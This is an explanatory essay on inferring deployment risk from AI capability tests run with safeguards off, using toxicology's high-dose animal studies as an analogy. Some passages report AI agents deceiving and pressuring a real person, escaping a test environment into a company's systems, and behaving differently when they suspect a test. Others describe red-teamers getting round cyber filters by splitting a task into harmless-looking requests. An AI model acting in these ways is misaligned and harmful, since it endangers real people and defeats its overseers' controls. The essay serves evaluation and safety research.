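# Extrapolating from guardrails-off dangerous capability tests to real deployment risk

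## What guardrails-off tests are, and why toxicology faces a similar problem

In a guardrails-off test, evaluators disable some or all of an AI model's protections against harmful use or harmful action and measure what the model can do. AI companies run these tests before releasing a model, and government evaluators and outside contractors run them too. Most people only encounter the model with its protections on, so someone has to judge what the test results mean for those people. Regulatory toxicology, the science behind legal limits on chemicals in food, water and air, has faced a similar problem for decades. Toxicologists give rats and mice far more of a chemical than people are normally exposed to, and infer from the results what small amounts might do to humans.

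A test in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the language models Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 illustrates the difficulty. Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 a collection of crashes in Firefox 147, a version of the web browser whose flaws Mozilla has since fixed. The model had to turn a crash into a working exploit, which is code that uses a flaw to make a program do what an attacker wants. With safeguards off, it succeeded in 245 of 250 attempts. An earlier model, Mythos 5, succeeded in 221.

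Fable 5.1, the version open to the general public, has the same weights (the learned numbers that make up a model). But when Fable's filters flag a cyber request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead on most interfaces. The filters fired consistently across Anthropic's cyber tests, so the company concluded that Fable 5.1 gives no more help with cyber tasks than Opus 4.8 does, and published no cyber capability scores for it. The test's 98% success rate (245 out of 250) would apply to a malicious Fable user only if the filters never worked, and Opus 4.8's rate would apply only if they always did. The test also left out Firefox's process sandbox, which an attacker would face in the real browser.

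OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives a comparable figure. GPT-5.6 Sol, tested without its production safeguards, tried to get into decoy systems outside its assigned task 56% of the time. OpenAI warned that this was behaviour under test conditions, not in normal use. The warning is correct, but it leaves the reader with no figure for normal use.

### What protects a model in use, and what evaluators remove

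Safeguards, or guardrails, are all the measures that limit harm from a model in use. The company trains the model itself to refuse some requests, such as those for help with a biological weapon. Classifiers are separate programs that monitor a model's inputs, outputs or internal activity and can block harmful content. To screen cyber requests to Fable 5.1, a probe monitors the model's internal activity on all traffic. Anything the probe flags goes to a second language model, which helps determine whether to block the conversation.

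Monitoring works over a longer period. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company reviews accounts whose activity crosses risk thresholds and can restrict or ban them. It also runs a monitor that reads an agent's reasoning and actions and can pause the work if the agent seems to be exceeding its instructions.

Access rules also determine who gets which version. On tasks that called for a proof-of-concept exploit (a demonstration that a flaw is usable), GPT-6 Astra completed 2.4% with standard access and 92% with the access OpenAI gives vetted security professionals. Both figures are accurate, but they describe different deployed systems. A deployed system is the model as people use it, together with its safeguards, tools, users and surroundings.

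Evaluators rarely remove every safeguard, and "safeguards off" covers several conditions. For the Firefox test, Anthropic turned off the classifiers, but Mythos 5.1 kept its refusal training. The company says at one point that Mythos 5.1 "has no safeguards", which cannot be literally true, because the same model without the production filters still gave a harmless response to about 95% of harmful single messages in another test. A helpful-only model has fewer safeguards because it lacks the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. Anthropic used an earlier helpful-only version for much of its biological testing, and found that even this version occasionally refused.

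Evaluators may also add things, such as internet access. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, disabled the developers' cyber classifiers and gave the models live internet access for a set of tests. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of 122 runs. In the most serious case, an agent invented fake identities to pressure a volunteer into accepting malicious code. Nobody had asked the agent to do this, so guardrails-off tests can show what a model does unprompted as well as what it would do for a criminal. The same month, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had reduced the models' cyber safeguards for the test, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026), and the public versions have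 stronger ones.

### Why evaluators remove protections

Safeguards can fail in several ways. Users find jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's refusals and filters. Thieves might steal the model's weights, or a malicious user might gain access to a vetted account. A developer who wants to know what a determined attacker could obtain therefore has to test the model without its safeguards. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023), an early statement of this approach, distinguishes dangerous-capability evaluations, which measure what a model can do, from alignment evaluations, which measure whether it is inclined to do harm. Its rule of thumb is to treat a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that it acts against its developers' wishes. That assumption helps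 developers decide how strong the protections need to be, but the result doesn't show how likely an attacker is to get past them.

For the same reason, evaluators work on elicitation, which means using prompts, tools, extra training or repeated attempts to draw out the most a model can do. They cannot be sure of reaching that maximum. OpenAI describes its capability results as a lower bound because better prompting or further training might bring out more.

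Evaluators also remove protections so that they don't mistake a refusal for an inability. OpenAI asked Astra 60 multiple-choice questions about the hands-on knowledge someone would need to create a biological threat. The model scored 63.33%, below the expert mark of 80%. When OpenAI counted every refusal or evasive answer as correct, the score rose by 16 questions to 90.00%, above the expert mark. The higher figure is an upper bound, because Astra may not have known the answers it withheld. A helpful-only version can narrow the range, but it can differ from the ordinary model in more than its refusals. On one protein-prediction task, OpenAI's helpful-only version scored 0.35 and the ordinary Astra scored 0.40.

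None of these scores measures harm. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), calls a capability dangerous when it materially weakens a constraint on a credible path to harm. The quantity of interest is uplift, meaning how much better people do at a harmful task with the model than with the tools they already have. The same model can give a novice and a state laboratory very different amounts of uplift because they start with very different skills and resources.

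### From test results to capability levels

Company safety frameworks use such results to judge whether a model has reached a capability threshold, or level. The company describes an ability that would worry it, picks relevant tests, sets a warning score for each, and weighs the scores together with trials and expert opinion. Anthropic's CB-1 level covers models that can significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use a known kind of chemical or biological weapon. CB-2 covers models that can substitute for the rare experts needed to develop a new kind. OpenAI's levels are High and Critical. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can, without human help, find unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems and build working exploits for them, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal. The level determines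 which safeguards the company must have. OpenAI rated Astra Critical in September 2026, after delaying parts of its development and release to strengthen protections. In the same announcement, it judged those protections good enough for release.

The two judgments are compatible because they concern different things. A hazard is something that could cause harm, exposure is how much contact people have with it, and risk is how likely and how bad the resulting harm is. A capability level describes a hazard. Locking acid in a cupboard instead of leaving it on a kitchen table makes it less likely to burn someone, but the acid is just as corrosive.

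### The standard rodent study

A bioassay is an experiment that measures a substance's effect on living animals. According to the US National Academies' *Building Confidence in New Evidence Streams for Human Health Risk Assessment* (2023), animal toxicity tests began in the 1920s with experiments to find the dose that kills half the animals, and the US National Cancer Institute later developed a cancer test in which rats and mice receive repeated doses. Animal toxicity testing is based on the premise that harm in other mammals is an adequate guide to harm in people unless there is evidence to the contrary.

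In the standard cancer study, a laboratory divides young rats or mice into an undosed control group and usually three dose groups, each with about 50 males and 50 females. The dosed animals receive the chemical for about two years, most of a rodent's life. Pathologists then examine tissues from every group under a microscope and compare the number of tumours. The top dose is close to the maximum tolerated dose, the highest that animals can take for a whole study without serious ill effects other than cancer. Toxicologists have long disputed whether the top dose should be so high.

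Animal studies use high doses because small groups of animals can't reliably reveal low risks. Suppose that a chemical, at the level people are normally exposed to, causes cancer in one person in 10,000. If 300 million people are exposed, that is 30,000 cases. But in a group of 50 equally sensitive animals at the same exposure, the chance of seeing even one tumour is about one in 200. If none of 50 control animals has a tumour, five of the 50 dosed animals must develop one for the difference to be statistically significant (one-sided, at the 5% level). The study can therefore detect risks of around one in ten, a thousand times larger than the risk in question.

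Tests of a well-protected AI model have the same problem. If 250 independent attempts to get an exploit out of such a model all failed, the true success rate could still be as high as 1.2% (the upper limit at 95% confidence), which is high for a product with millions of users. Testers in both fields therefore use extreme conditions, so that a small test will show an effect, and then extrapolate to ordinary conditions.

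### The four steps of risk assessment

In 1983 the US National Research Council set out a four-step scheme for that reasoning in *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government*, which toxicologists call the Red Book. The scheme is still in use, and each step has a rough counterpart for AI.

| Step | Question in toxicology | Counterpart for an AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard identification | Can the chemical cause this harm at all? | Can the model do the harmful thing with its protections off? |
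| Dose-response assessment | How does the chance of harm change with the dose? | How does the chance of harmful help or action change as protections come back on? |
| Exposure assessment | How many people take in the chemical, and how much? | How often does someone meet the model with its protections missing or beaten? |
| Risk characterisation | How likely and how bad is the harm, and how sure is the estimate? | The same question, about the deployed system |

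Assessors reason back from high doses to low ones mainly in dose-response assessment. They start from a dose and its effect in the observed data, called the point of departure. Below that dose they have no usable data, so they need a rule. For many carcinogens, US regulators have used the linear no-threshold assumption, under which risk falls in proportion to dose and reaches zero only at zero dose. They may depart from it if they understand the substance's mode of action, the chain of biological events that produces its effect, well enough to show that small doses do not trigger it. For most harms other than cancer, they take a dose that seemed safe in the study and divide it by uncertainty factors, which allow for what the study cannot show. A common choice is ten for the step from animals to people and another ten for differences among people, so the permitted dose is a hundredth of the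 one that seemed safe.

A default assumption is a rule that regulators use when evidence is missing and keep until there is good enough evidence for an exception. Regulators follow some defaults that nobody chose. The National Academies recall that a 2009 report urged the US Environmental Protection Agency to address one of these, the practice of treating chemicals that lack data as if they posed no risk. An AI developer could unintentionally do the same with a dangerous ability that nobody has tested for.

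### Where the comparison is weak

AI evaluators do not have to extrapolate between species, as toxicologists do from rats to people, because Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 share the same weights. In other respects their task is harder. Guardrails are not a single quantity like a dose, so half of them does not mean half the protection. Attackers, unlike chemicals, also look for ways around restrictions. Testers whom Anthropic hired to attack Fable 5.1 got no working exploit from it alone, but in four sessions they obtained one by splitting the job into harmless-looking requests and having a weaker model supply the missing pieces. Unlike a rat's tumour rate, a model's behaviour may also change if it believes, rightly or wrongly, that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. AISI could not establish how far its agents believed they were in a fictional scenario when they targeted real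 people.

### The order of the inference

An assessor who has a guardrails-off result first defines the exact question about deployment and records every way the test differed from deployment. The assessor then judges how severe the test was, or should be, and checks whether the test conditions themselves produced the result. The next steps are to estimate what happens with guardrails partly or fully in place, correct for the gap between a test task and real harm, and estimate how often people encounter the system without working guardrails. The assessor checks that last estimate against evidence from actual use, and only then writes down a risk judgment and makes a decision based on it.

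## Fixing the question and recording how the test differs from deployment

The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a test in which two OpenAI models took over a simulated company network, called Zero Energy, in every run they completed. The institute had disabled the models' cyber safeguards. A hospital manager might wonder whether anyone with a ChatGPT account can now break into the hospital's computers. A manager at OpenAI might wonder whether agents working inside the company could get into systems they aren't authorized to use. The test is relevant to both questions, but each needs different further evidence. An assessor therefore starts by writing down which version of the model the judgment concerns, who will use it, which protections will be on and what harm is in question.

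Toxicologists do something similar when a solvent causes tumours in rats. They can use the same rat study to assess the risk to factory workers who breathe the solvent all day and to families with a trace of it in their well water, but they judge the two groups separately because the amount, the route into the body and the people exposed all differ. With an AI model, the protections also differ between groups.

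### Five deployments that need different inferences

Safeguards are on in public use, and a guardrails-off test doesn't measure how often, or how completely, malicious users get past them. Safeguards also vary among public users. OpenAI applies stricter refusals to accounts it considers higher risk, so the assessor has to specify which accounts the judgment covers.

Some models have looser safeguards for vetted users. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* introduces a model for approved defenders, which the company trained to find exploitable flaws while staying within the scope a security researcher sets. These users run into few refusals, so a guardrails-off score is a close estimate of the help they get. The risk depends mostly on whether a criminal could pass the vetting or take over an approved account, and whether monitoring would catch it. The model could also harm honest customers by straying outside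 the scope they set.

Developers also use their own models, often before the public does. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* treats research, internal deployment and external deployment as separate stages with different protections. Models under research stay in sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments). OpenAI required GPT-6 Astra to pass an alignment evaluation before employees could use it, and monitors its full trajectories (records of its reasoning and actions). Few employees are likely to want help with a cyberattack, but an internal agent may have access to the company's code and computers. For internal use, the assessor needs to know less about jailbreaks and more about how the model behaves on long tasks and what the monitors miss.

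The guardrails-off result applies almost directly if a developer publishes a model's weights or a thief steals them. The developer's filters, monitoring and account bans are then gone, and further training can remove the refusals. The result is also a minimum estimate of what the model can do, because whoever holds the weights can keep improving it with training and tools. The main uncertainties are who has the weights and whether they can afford the computers to run them.

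Finally, a model can act harmfully without being asked, as agents did in the institute's July 2026 test and in the Hugging Face break-in. A filter that looks for malicious requests may miss this, because there is no malicious request to block. In the Zero Energy test, the models had instructions to take over the network. Their success shows what such a model could do if it acted harmfully without instructions, but not how often it would. To estimate that, the assessor needs tests in which the harmful action is not part of the assignment.

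A developer can reasonably make opposite decisions about the same model in different cases, such as selling access to it but refusing to publish its weights.

### The Zero Energy test

*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes the test's design, drawing on the institute's technical report. Zero Energy imitates the network of a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. It has three separate Windows domains (groups of accounts and computers under common control) for the main business, system management and research. The network signs or encrypts its internal traffic, administrators have a dedicated workstation, and security software runs on the machines. The institute built the range with the security company SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review its security architecture.

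Each model started on a computer with hacking tools and a connection to the network, but had no login details. It had to recover the password hash of the research domain's main administrator. A password hash is the scrambled form in which Windows stores a password, and this one would give the model control of the domain's Windows systems. The institute told the models this objective but gave them no hints. Unlike in its earlier ranges, the institute did not plant a weak route in Zero Energy for models to find.

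GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 of 12 runs. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, completed 11 runs and succeeded in all of them. An unrelated infrastructure fault ended the twelfth early. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), the widely quoted figures of 5 hours 18 minutes and $50 come from GPT-6.2 Astra's single best run. Its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

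Twelve successes in 12 runs are compatible with a true success rate as low as 78% (the lower limit at 95% confidence). That limit applies only to Zero Energy, because the institute ran the model against that one network all 12 times. The runs provide little evidence about how much networks vary.

### Listing the differences

Suppose the question is how likely a malicious member of the public is to take over an ordinary company's network using the released GPT-6.2 Astra. The table compares that situation with the test. "Overstates" means the difference makes the risk look higher in the test than it really is, and "understates" means it makes the risk look lower.

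| Condition | Zero Energy test | Malicious member of the public | Effect on the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals | Cyber safeguards off | On, and stricter for high-risk accounts | Overstates |
| Classifiers | Cyber safeguards off | On | Overstates |
| Account monitoring | No risk of a ban | OpenAI can restrict or ban the account | Overstates |
| Active defenders | Automated protection, no security team | Anything from nobody to a team on watch day and night | Overstates, except where the victim has no team |
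| Starting access | Accidental foothold, no login details | Usually outside the network | Overstates, unless the attacker already has a foothold |
| Windows settings and patches | One set of protections off, patches from before September 2026 | Varies widely | Overstates for well-kept networks, may understate for neglected ones |
| Goal | Recover one password hash | Steal data, cause damage or stay hidden | Overstates |
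| Internet access | Off | On | Understates |
| Hints and human help | Objective only | A skilled person could steer the model | Understates |
| Attempts | 12 runs, one of them cut short for GPT-6 Astra | As many as the attacker can afford, though failures may alert the victim | Understates |
| Compute and tools | Median cost of $168 | A rich attacker could spend more and build better tools | Understates |
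| Scope instructions | Instructions to take over this network | The attacker would give similar ones | Little effect |
| Type of network | Small, with no cloud services or real users | Usually larger, with both | Either |
| Model version | Pre-release | Released | Unclear |

Some differences matter far more than others, so counting the entries for each side in the last column would be misleading. Working refusals and classifiers could turn near-certain success into near-certain failure. Extra attempts hardly matter for a model that already succeeds every time, but they matter much more for GPT-5.6 Sol, which the institute thinks might have solved the range with more time, more tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes) or different prompts.

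The test had no security team, which is probably one of its larger differences from deployment. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation of the earlier Astra model, gives an average success rate of 100% on simulated network attacks but only 52% on evasion challenges, barely above GPT-5.6 Sol's 51%. That weakness could make an attack fail if real defenders are watching. This evidence is indirect because the evaluation used challenges other than the Zero Energy network and tested GPT-6 Astra rather than GPT-6.2 Astra.

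Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets, but the same model beat Zero Energy, which the institute counts as hardened. The testers may have used different standards for "hardened", or one may have got better performance from the model. An assessor should record the actual defences instead of relying on the word "hardened". In Zero Energy, for example, the institute had turned off a group of Windows protections, including Credential Guard, because they worked poorly on the simulated machines.

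The foothold came from a misconfigured router in the range. As Zorz explains, a model could make its connections appear to come from inside the network and reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. This makes the test a poor measure of whether GPT-6.2 Astra can break in from outside, but a better one of what it could do after an employee had opened an infected attachment. The institute plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version of the range.

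The entry in a row can therefore change with the question. For internal use by the developer, a starting position inside the network may be realistic, because the company's own agents already work there. For stolen weights, refusals, classifiers and account monitoring are no longer differences between the test and deployment, because the thief faces none of them. For a model acting without being asked, the row for scope instructions goes from the least important to perhaps the most important, because in the test the intention to attack came from the instructions.

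The version row is easy to overlook. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the test ran from 10 to 13 November, shortly before the model's release on 17 November. OpenAI says it launched the model with tighter safeguards for higher-risk cyber help and extra vetting for users who wanted broader access.

Toxicologists allow for such differences with deliberately cautious uncertainty factors. AI evaluators have no agreed factors, and some of the differences they face raise the success rate while others lower it, so they can't simply multiply factors together. For now, an assessor can use the table to decide what further evidence to look for, but not to calculate a corrected success rate.

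### How the result can be a floor and still not describe public use

Thesis9 reports that the AI Security Institute calls its result "a floor, not a ceiling". The institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) also warns in its abstract that the results do not reflect performance with safeguards engaged, as they are in public deployment. The two statements concern different quantities, so the institute is not saying that the figure is both too low and too high.

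Let *T* be the success rate in the test and *M* the highest rate that anyone could get from the unprotected model on the same network, with the best tools and unlimited effort. *T* is a floor for *M*, which may be higher because the testers may not have found the best method. Let *P* be the success rate of a member of the public who attacks the same network with the safeguards on. *P* can't be higher than *M*, because safeguards don't add ability, but it could be higher or lower than *T*. *P* is zero if the safeguards never fail, and could be close to *M* if an attacker can switch them off completely with a jailbreak.

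The floor also applies only to Zero Energy as the institute built it, with no security team and an accidental foothold. Even the unprotected model might succeed less often against a network that had a security team and lacked that foothold. Better tools, a larger budget or human help can only raise the best achievable result, but a better-defended target can lower it. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded, so its floor is zero, which does not show that someone else would also fail with it.

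### Reporting results with and without safeguards

Ideally, a reader who wants to know *P* would also have a result from the same task with the safeguards on. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) argues that companies should always publish both. The test with safeguards on shows whether the safeguards work, but like the guardrails-off result, it gives only a lower limit on the possible harm, because testers may miss a better jailbreak.

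The paper sorts the possible results into four combinations:

| Dangerous ability without safeguards | Response to dangerous requests with safeguards | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Refuses reliably | The model is probably safe to offer as a service, and even to release as open weights |
| Low | Often complies | The model may be safe to deploy, but the developer needs better safeguards before it deploys a stronger one |
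| High | Refuses reliably | A restricted service may be safe, but the developer should keep the weights secure and not release them |
| High | Often complies | The developer should not deploy the model in any form until the safeguards improve |

A company that published only a low guardrails-off result could miss the problem in the second row, where the model is harmless only because it isn't very capable. The next model might be capable and have the same weak refusals. If a company published only a high refusal rate, readers couldn't tell the first row from the third, in which a stolen copy of the model would be dangerous.

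Bowen and colleagues tried the scheme on four older models. They had no access to versions without safeguards, so they estimated ability from about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions that were mild enough for the models to answer. They had a model rewrite the questions as open-ended requests and kept the 39 that a safety filter classed as unsafe. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o both answered 70% to 75% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, but GPT-4o complied with about half of the unsafe requests and o1 with no more than 15%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro answered fewer of the multiple-choice questions correctly and complied with 10% to 15% of the unsafe requests.

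*Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) uses cut-offs of 60% for knowledge and 20% for compliance, which put GPT-4o in the worst category and o1 in the one above it. If the knowledge cut-off rises to 80%, all four models count as having low ability. The researchers say they chose the thresholds only for illustration. The example shows that two models with equal ability can need different treatment, but a model's category depends heavily on where the cut-offs are set. The compliance rates are also rough because they are based on only 39 requests.

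In the paper's survey of company reports, OpenAI's report on o1 was the only one with detailed results of both kinds. Anthropic had published results for versions of its models that seldom refused, and Google had published results only with safeguards on. Outside evaluators mostly tested the protected versions, perhaps because they had no access to others. That part of the survey is now out of date, since the institute and other outside testers have tested models with safeguards off in 2026.

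One objection to the proposal is that a developer needs only one good argument for safety. If a model can't do anything dangerous, its refusal rate makes no difference to today's risk. This is correct for the present release, but Bowen and colleagues answer that the refusal rate is still useful for planning, because it gives early warning about the safeguards a stronger model will need. Making a helpful-only version just for testing also creates a model worth stealing, which they would protect with strict security. They accept that their scheme deals with misuse and not with models that act harmfully on their own. For those models, the assessor needs evidence on the model's behaviour and on the monitoring instead of a refusal rate.

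SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) uses paired reporting and also shows what it can miss. SecureBio, an independent evaluator of biological risks, tested the same underlying model with different safeguards. One task measured whether an agent could get round the screening that DNA manufacturers use to catch dangerous orders. A version without any biological safeguards scored 69.8% and refused nothing, while the model with full production safeguards refused every request. But when OpenAI turned off only the classifiers, an early version refused just 2.1% of requests, whereas earlier models had refused all of them. Nearly all the refusals had therefore depended on the classifiers, which would not have been clear from a report covering only the two extremes. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request even without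 classifiers.

The published results for Zero Energy cover only the safeguards-off half of the pair. GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, but this does not mean that an attacker would succeed 8.5% of the time with safeguards on. The refusal rate is for individual requests, while taking over a network requires a long series of actions, and an attacker can rephrase a refused request. The rate also leaves out the classifiers and account bans, and it was not measured on GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI says in the newer model's system card that it adjusted the refusals after finding that resistance to jailbreaks had got worse (summarised in Mowshowitz, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*).

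## Choosing how severe the test should be

In the Zero Energy test, the AI Security Institute gave the models conditions that few attackers will have, rather than testing them as the public uses them, with every safeguard on. Toxicologists likewise rarely give rats only the trace of solvent that a family drinks in its well water, because a small study under ordinary conditions will usually find nothing, and finding nothing in a small study rules out very little.

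### What a result of zero rules out

Suppose 50 rats receive a chemical and none develops a tumour. If each rat's chance of a tumour is *p*, the chance that none of the 50 develops one is (1 − *p*)⁵⁰. The 95% upper confidence limit is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%, which is 5.8%. If the true rate were higher, fewer than one such study in 20 would end without a tumour. For *n* animals the limit is roughly 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.

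Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, an article for surgeons, takes the rule from a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley and warns against assuming that an operation is safe because no patient has yet been harmed. The rule works equally well for failed attempts to get harmful help from an AI model.

| Trials without a single event | Upper limit on the true rate (95% confidence) |
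|---|---|
| 12 | 22% (3/*n* gives 25%, because the shortcut is rough for small numbers) |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 250 | 1.2% |
| 24,000 | 1 in 8,000 |
| 3 million | 1 in a million |

Animal studies are usually less sensitive than this, because some rodents develop tumours without being dosed. For a study in which 5 of 50 control animals have tumours, the National Research Council's *Issues in Risk Assessment* (1993) gives 10 of 50 dosed animals as the smallest significant result. That looks too low, because the usual one-sided exact test at the 5% level requires 13. The chemical would have to raise the tumour rate from 10% to 26% for the difference to be significant.

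People can easily mistake an upper limit for an estimate. Suppose testers have attacked one filter 50 times and another 300 times, and nothing has got past either. The upper limits on the attack success rate are 6% and 1%, so the first filter looks six times worse, but only because it has had less testing. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that using upper limits to be cautious may backfire when the numbers go into later predictions or decisions. They prefer a Bayesian estimate, which combines the test result with what people knew beforehand.

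A Bayesian who knows nothing beforehand still has to choose a starting point, and the choice matters when the count is zero. After no tumours in 50 animals, someone who initially treated every rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely would estimate a tumour rate of 1.9%. Another standard starting point, the Jeffreys prior, gives 1.0%. Winkler and his co-authors therefore advise that "it is better to be candid than conservative" and want analysts to use real information, which for a filter might be the record of similar filters.

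### Questions that cost too much to answer directly

Toxicologists have tried using far more animals. In the ED01 study, researchers in the United States gave a known carcinogen, 2-acetylaminofluorene, to about 24,000 mice. ED01 is the dose that causes tumours in 1% of animals, so even a study this large was designed to measure risks of around one in 100. If every mouse had received the same low dose and none had developed a tumour, the true risk could still have been one in 8,000, which is higher than the one-in-10,000 risk in the first section's example.

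In *Science and Trans-Science* (1972), the physicist Alvin Weinberg calculated how many mice it would take to detect the genetic effect of a low dose of radiation. High-dose experiments had shown that about 30 roentgens of X-rays double the mutation rate in mice. If the effect is proportional to dose, 150 millirems, close to the yearly exposure that standard-setting bodies accepted at the time, should raise the rate by half a per cent. Researchers would need about 8 billion mice to check this directly at 95% confidence, and 195 million at 60% confidence. Even if the mice received 30 times that dose, to imitate what a woman might receive over her childbearing years, the study would need about 10 million.

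He called such questions trans-scientific, meaning that they are questions of fact that scientists can state precisely but cannot answer by scientific methods. He gave the chance of a catastrophic reactor accident as another example. Engineers can calculate it from the failure rates of the parts, but they can't prove that they have thought of every way the reactor might fail, and nobody will run 1,000 reactors for 10,000 years to check. He also used the term for predictions of what particular people will do, because individuals vary too much. Weinberg wanted scientists to settle whatever they could first. He favoured formal hearings for the remaining factual disputes, with experts on each side facing questioning.

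AI evaluators can afford some tests that toxicologists can't. If one message and its reply cost a cent, 3 million attempts would cost $30,000, and a result of zero would put the upper limit at one in a million. Long tasks cost far more. The median cost of a GPT-6.2 Astra run on Zero Energy was $168, and 3 million runs at that price would cost about $500 million.

Even in the less expensive version, the limit applies only to the kinds of message the testers sent, and making more attempts won't extend it to the other kinds that attackers will look for. Evaluators can therefore solve Weinberg's problem of expense, at least for short exchanges, without solving his problem of predicting how people will behave.

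A test without safeguards avoids both difficulties, but it measures something else. Its success rate is large enough to measure in a few dozen runs. It can also make the harder measurement unnecessary, because if a model can't do the harmful task even without safeguards, how often the safeguards fail matters much less. Toxicologists use the maximum tolerated dose for the same two reasons, and they have argued for decades about whether such a high dose itself causes the effect they are trying to measure.

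### The objection to the maximum tolerated dose

*Chemical carcinogenesis* (Ames and Gold, 1990) reports that 212 of 350 synthetic chemicals tested in both rats and mice caused cancer, as did 37 of 77 natural ones. Toxicologists had originally expected only a small share of chemicals to be carcinogens. With more than half testing positive, either carcinogens are much more common than toxicologists expected or the test produces positives too easily.

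Ames and Gold attributed the tumours to the high dose. They estimated that normal metabolism damages the DNA in each rat cell about 100,000 times a day, and that the cell repairs nearly all of it. If a cell divides before repairing some of the damage, that damage can become a permanent mutation. A near-toxic dose kills cells, and the surviving cells divide to replace them. This extra division causes more mutations and eventually more tumours, even if the chemical does not damage DNA directly. About 40% of the chemicals that caused cancer at the maximum tolerated dose did not cause mutations in a standard test on *Salmonella* bacteria, which fits this explanation.

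If the explanation is right, risk should fall faster than dose. A tenth of the dose would kill few or no cells, so it would carry much less than a tenth of the risk. Ames and Gold found this pattern in the ED01 study and in experiments with several other chemicals. They concluded that rodent carcinogens may be far less dangerous to people at ordinary exposures than regulators assumed. They still thought it prudent to assume that a chemical that causes cancer in both rats and mice at high doses may do so in people at similarly high doses.

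Ames and Gold's paper also reports evidence that fits their argument less well. An analysis of 53 carcinogens found that organ damage had no major effect on whether tumours developed. Ames and Gold replied that the analysts had not measured cell division, which can be high in tissue that looks healthy under a microscope. That is a fair reply, but it means those studies did not directly test the central step of their argument.

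*New views on the hypothesis of respiratory cancer risk*, a review of the evidence on nickel, cites a later calculation by the toxicologist Gaylor that about 92% of all chemicals would test positive at the maximum tolerated dose if each group had about 200 animals instead of 50. If nearly every chemical tests positive, the test can't help a regulator decide which ones to control.

### The case for keeping it

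Much of the case for high doses appears in a 1993 report by a National Research Council committee, which looked at how laboratories had chosen the chemicals they tested. Laboratories tested 255 chemicals because they already suspected them, and 169 of these (66%) caused cancer in animals. Of the 127 they tested for other reasons, 26 (20%) did. The combined rate is 51%, so the finding that about half of tested chemicals cause cancer in animals could arise simply because laboratories test suspicious chemicals first. Ames and Gold had considered this explanation and rejected it because they thought laboratories chose most chemicals for their wide industrial use. The 20% figure is a serious problem for their position, although it is still a high rate.

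The National Research Council also reported that researchers had adequately tested roughly 39 known human carcinogens in animals, and that all of them caused cancer in at least one species. The test is therefore very sensitive, meaning it rarely misses a real human carcinogen. Nobody knew its specificity, or how well it avoids false alarms, because scientists had firmly established so few chemicals as harmless to people.

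Both sides could cite evidence on lower doses. In one analysis of 52 animal carcinogens, 34 produced a significant increase in tumours at a dose below the maximum, and most of the others produced an increase too small to be significant. But Ames and Gold cited an analysis of 52 tests in which more than two thirds of the carcinogenic effects would have gone undetected if the top dose had been half as high. The two findings may be compatible, because the first is a count of chemicals and the second of effects. If a chemical causes several kinds of tumour, a test at half the dose could miss most of them and still identify the chemical as a carcinogen.

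High doses can also make a chemical look safer than it is. Enzymes in the body turn benzene and vinyl chloride into cancer-causing products, but large doses soon overload those enzymes. Beyond that point, extra benzene produces proportionally less of the harmful product, so a straight line drawn down from the high dose understates the risk at a low one. The error probably runs the other way for methylene chloride in mice, because high doses push more of it down a pathway that may cause liver tumours. An assessor who knows only that the dose was extreme can't tell whether the test overstates or understates the risk.

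### How the committee split

All 17 members of the committee agreed that standard studies generally detect an increase in tumours only near the maximum tolerated dose, so a chemical's apparent strength as a carcinogen depends partly on how much of it an animal can survive. They also agreed that laboratories should explain how they chose their doses. But six members dissented from the main recommendation.

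The majority wanted to keep the maximum tolerated dose and add lower ones, from half of it down to a tenth or less. A chemical that caused no tumours in either sex of two species would generally need no more cancer tests. If a chemical did cause tumours, researchers would investigate how, and whether the same could happen in people. The majority argued that scientists had not yet confirmed any mechanism that would justify lowering the top dose, and that it is easier to interpret a high-dose result than to guess what it would have been.

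The minority wanted a panel of experts to study each chemical first and then set the top dose at the highest level likely to give results relevant to people. They pointed out that the test was originally meant to find out whether a chemical can cause cancer in animals at all, whereas regulators now want to know whether it is likely to cause cancer in people. According to the National Research Council, the majority replied that a lower top dose would make the test less sensitive. It would also make a negative result harder to interpret, because a higher dose might have produced tumours.

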